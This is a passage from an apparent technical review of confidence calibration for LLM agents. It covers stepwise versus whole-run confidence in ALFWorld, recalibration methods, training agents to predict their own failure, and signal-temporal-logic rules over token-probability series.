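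In the invented example, the chance of ten right steps in a row is 0.833 × 0.9⁹, or 32%, while multiplying ten confidences of 83% gives only 16%. If the average error rate is fixed, positive dependence makes a perfect run more likely, because clustered errors leave more runs without any. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues instead that correlated errors make failure exponentially more likely, but its formula can't hold for long runs because it would eventually give a failure probability above 1. A rising error rate better explains the paper's finding that reliability falls faster than expected as tasks get longer.

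Lin and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence in ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps per run. They counted a step as right if it did not take the agent further from its goal. The table shows stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Confidence in | Steps 1 to 10 | Steps 41 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | The run | −12 | +42 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | The current step | −23 | −31 |
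| Llama-3.1-8B | The run | +30 | +83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The current step | −11 | −13 |

Late in a run, both models were overconfident about eventual success and underconfident about the current step, so a correction fitted to one kind of confidence would have made the other worse. Part of the late overconfidence arises because successful runs tend to finish early. An agent still working at step 45 will therefore probably fail, and its stated confidence in eventual success should be low. A forecast based only on the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, compared with 0.533 for the model's own confidence in the run.

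The runs also show how much an error should lower a model's confidence that it will complete the run. Qwen3.5-9B completed 51% of its runs overall, but only 10% of those in which it made an error. Its average confidence in the first wrong action was 86%, so that confidence was little help in detecting the mistake as it happened.

A single fixed map can again lower the overall calibration error while leaving late steps overconfident. On questions that require several searches, Lin and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the run confidence of Qwen2.5-32B, with all steps pooled. The overall calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the overconfidence at late steps hardly changed. Fitting a separate offset for each stage of the run would address this, but few runs reach the late stages, so there is little data for fitting those offsets. The number of forecasts also overstates the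 amount of independent evidence. The 512 ALFWorld runs with Qwen3.5-9B contain about 17,000 steps, but they provide only 512 outcomes for confidence in the run, from 134 different tasks.

Another approach is to train the agent to state calibrated confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-7B at each step according to the Brier score of its stated confidence against the final result of the run. In ALFWorld, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mainly learned to recognise at the start of a run which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, which it would need to do to react to its own errors.

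### Stepwise confidence as a signal over time

The simplest ways to turn a series of step confidences into one number are to take the last, the lowest or the average. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares all three, each of which discards the order of most steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead uses the token probabilities from every step of the run.

In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) look for patterns in how a model's confidence changes over the steps of a written solution. They average the token probabilities within each step, which gives a series such as 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6. They then use signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a quantity changes, to search for rules that separate right solutions from wrong ones. A rule might require confidence to stay above 0.7 from the second step to the fifth, or to reach 0.9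 at least once. Each rule produces a score for how clearly the series satisfies it, and a fitted curve turns the score into a probability that the answer is right. A small neural network adjusts the rules' thresholds for each question.

With Qwen3-8B, the method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.035 on questions about cause and effect, compared with 0.200 for the average token probability. On a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks, its ECE was 0.052, compared with 0.339. The gain was smaller on mathematics, where its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.150, and another method that uses the model's internal activations reached 0.064.

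The order of the steps probably accounts for only part of these gains. The method fits its final curve to answers marked right or wrong, much as Platt scaling does, while the average token probability was not corrected this way. The main results do not include the fairer comparison, which would apply Platt scaling to the average. On science questions with Gemma-3-12B, the method had a low ECE of 0.048 but a Brier score of 0.245, about the same as stating 50% every time. Agreement among several sampled answers scored 0.049.

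The rules that identified wrong solutions were more similar across tasks than those that identified right ones. When Mao and colleagues applied rules from the mixed reasoning tasks to science questions with Qwen3-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.506 with both kinds of rule and 0.176 with only the rules for wrong solutions. Rules learned on the science questions gave an ECE of 0.005. These tests used finished solutions to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so they don't show whether the same patterns could be used to predict failure while an agent is still working.
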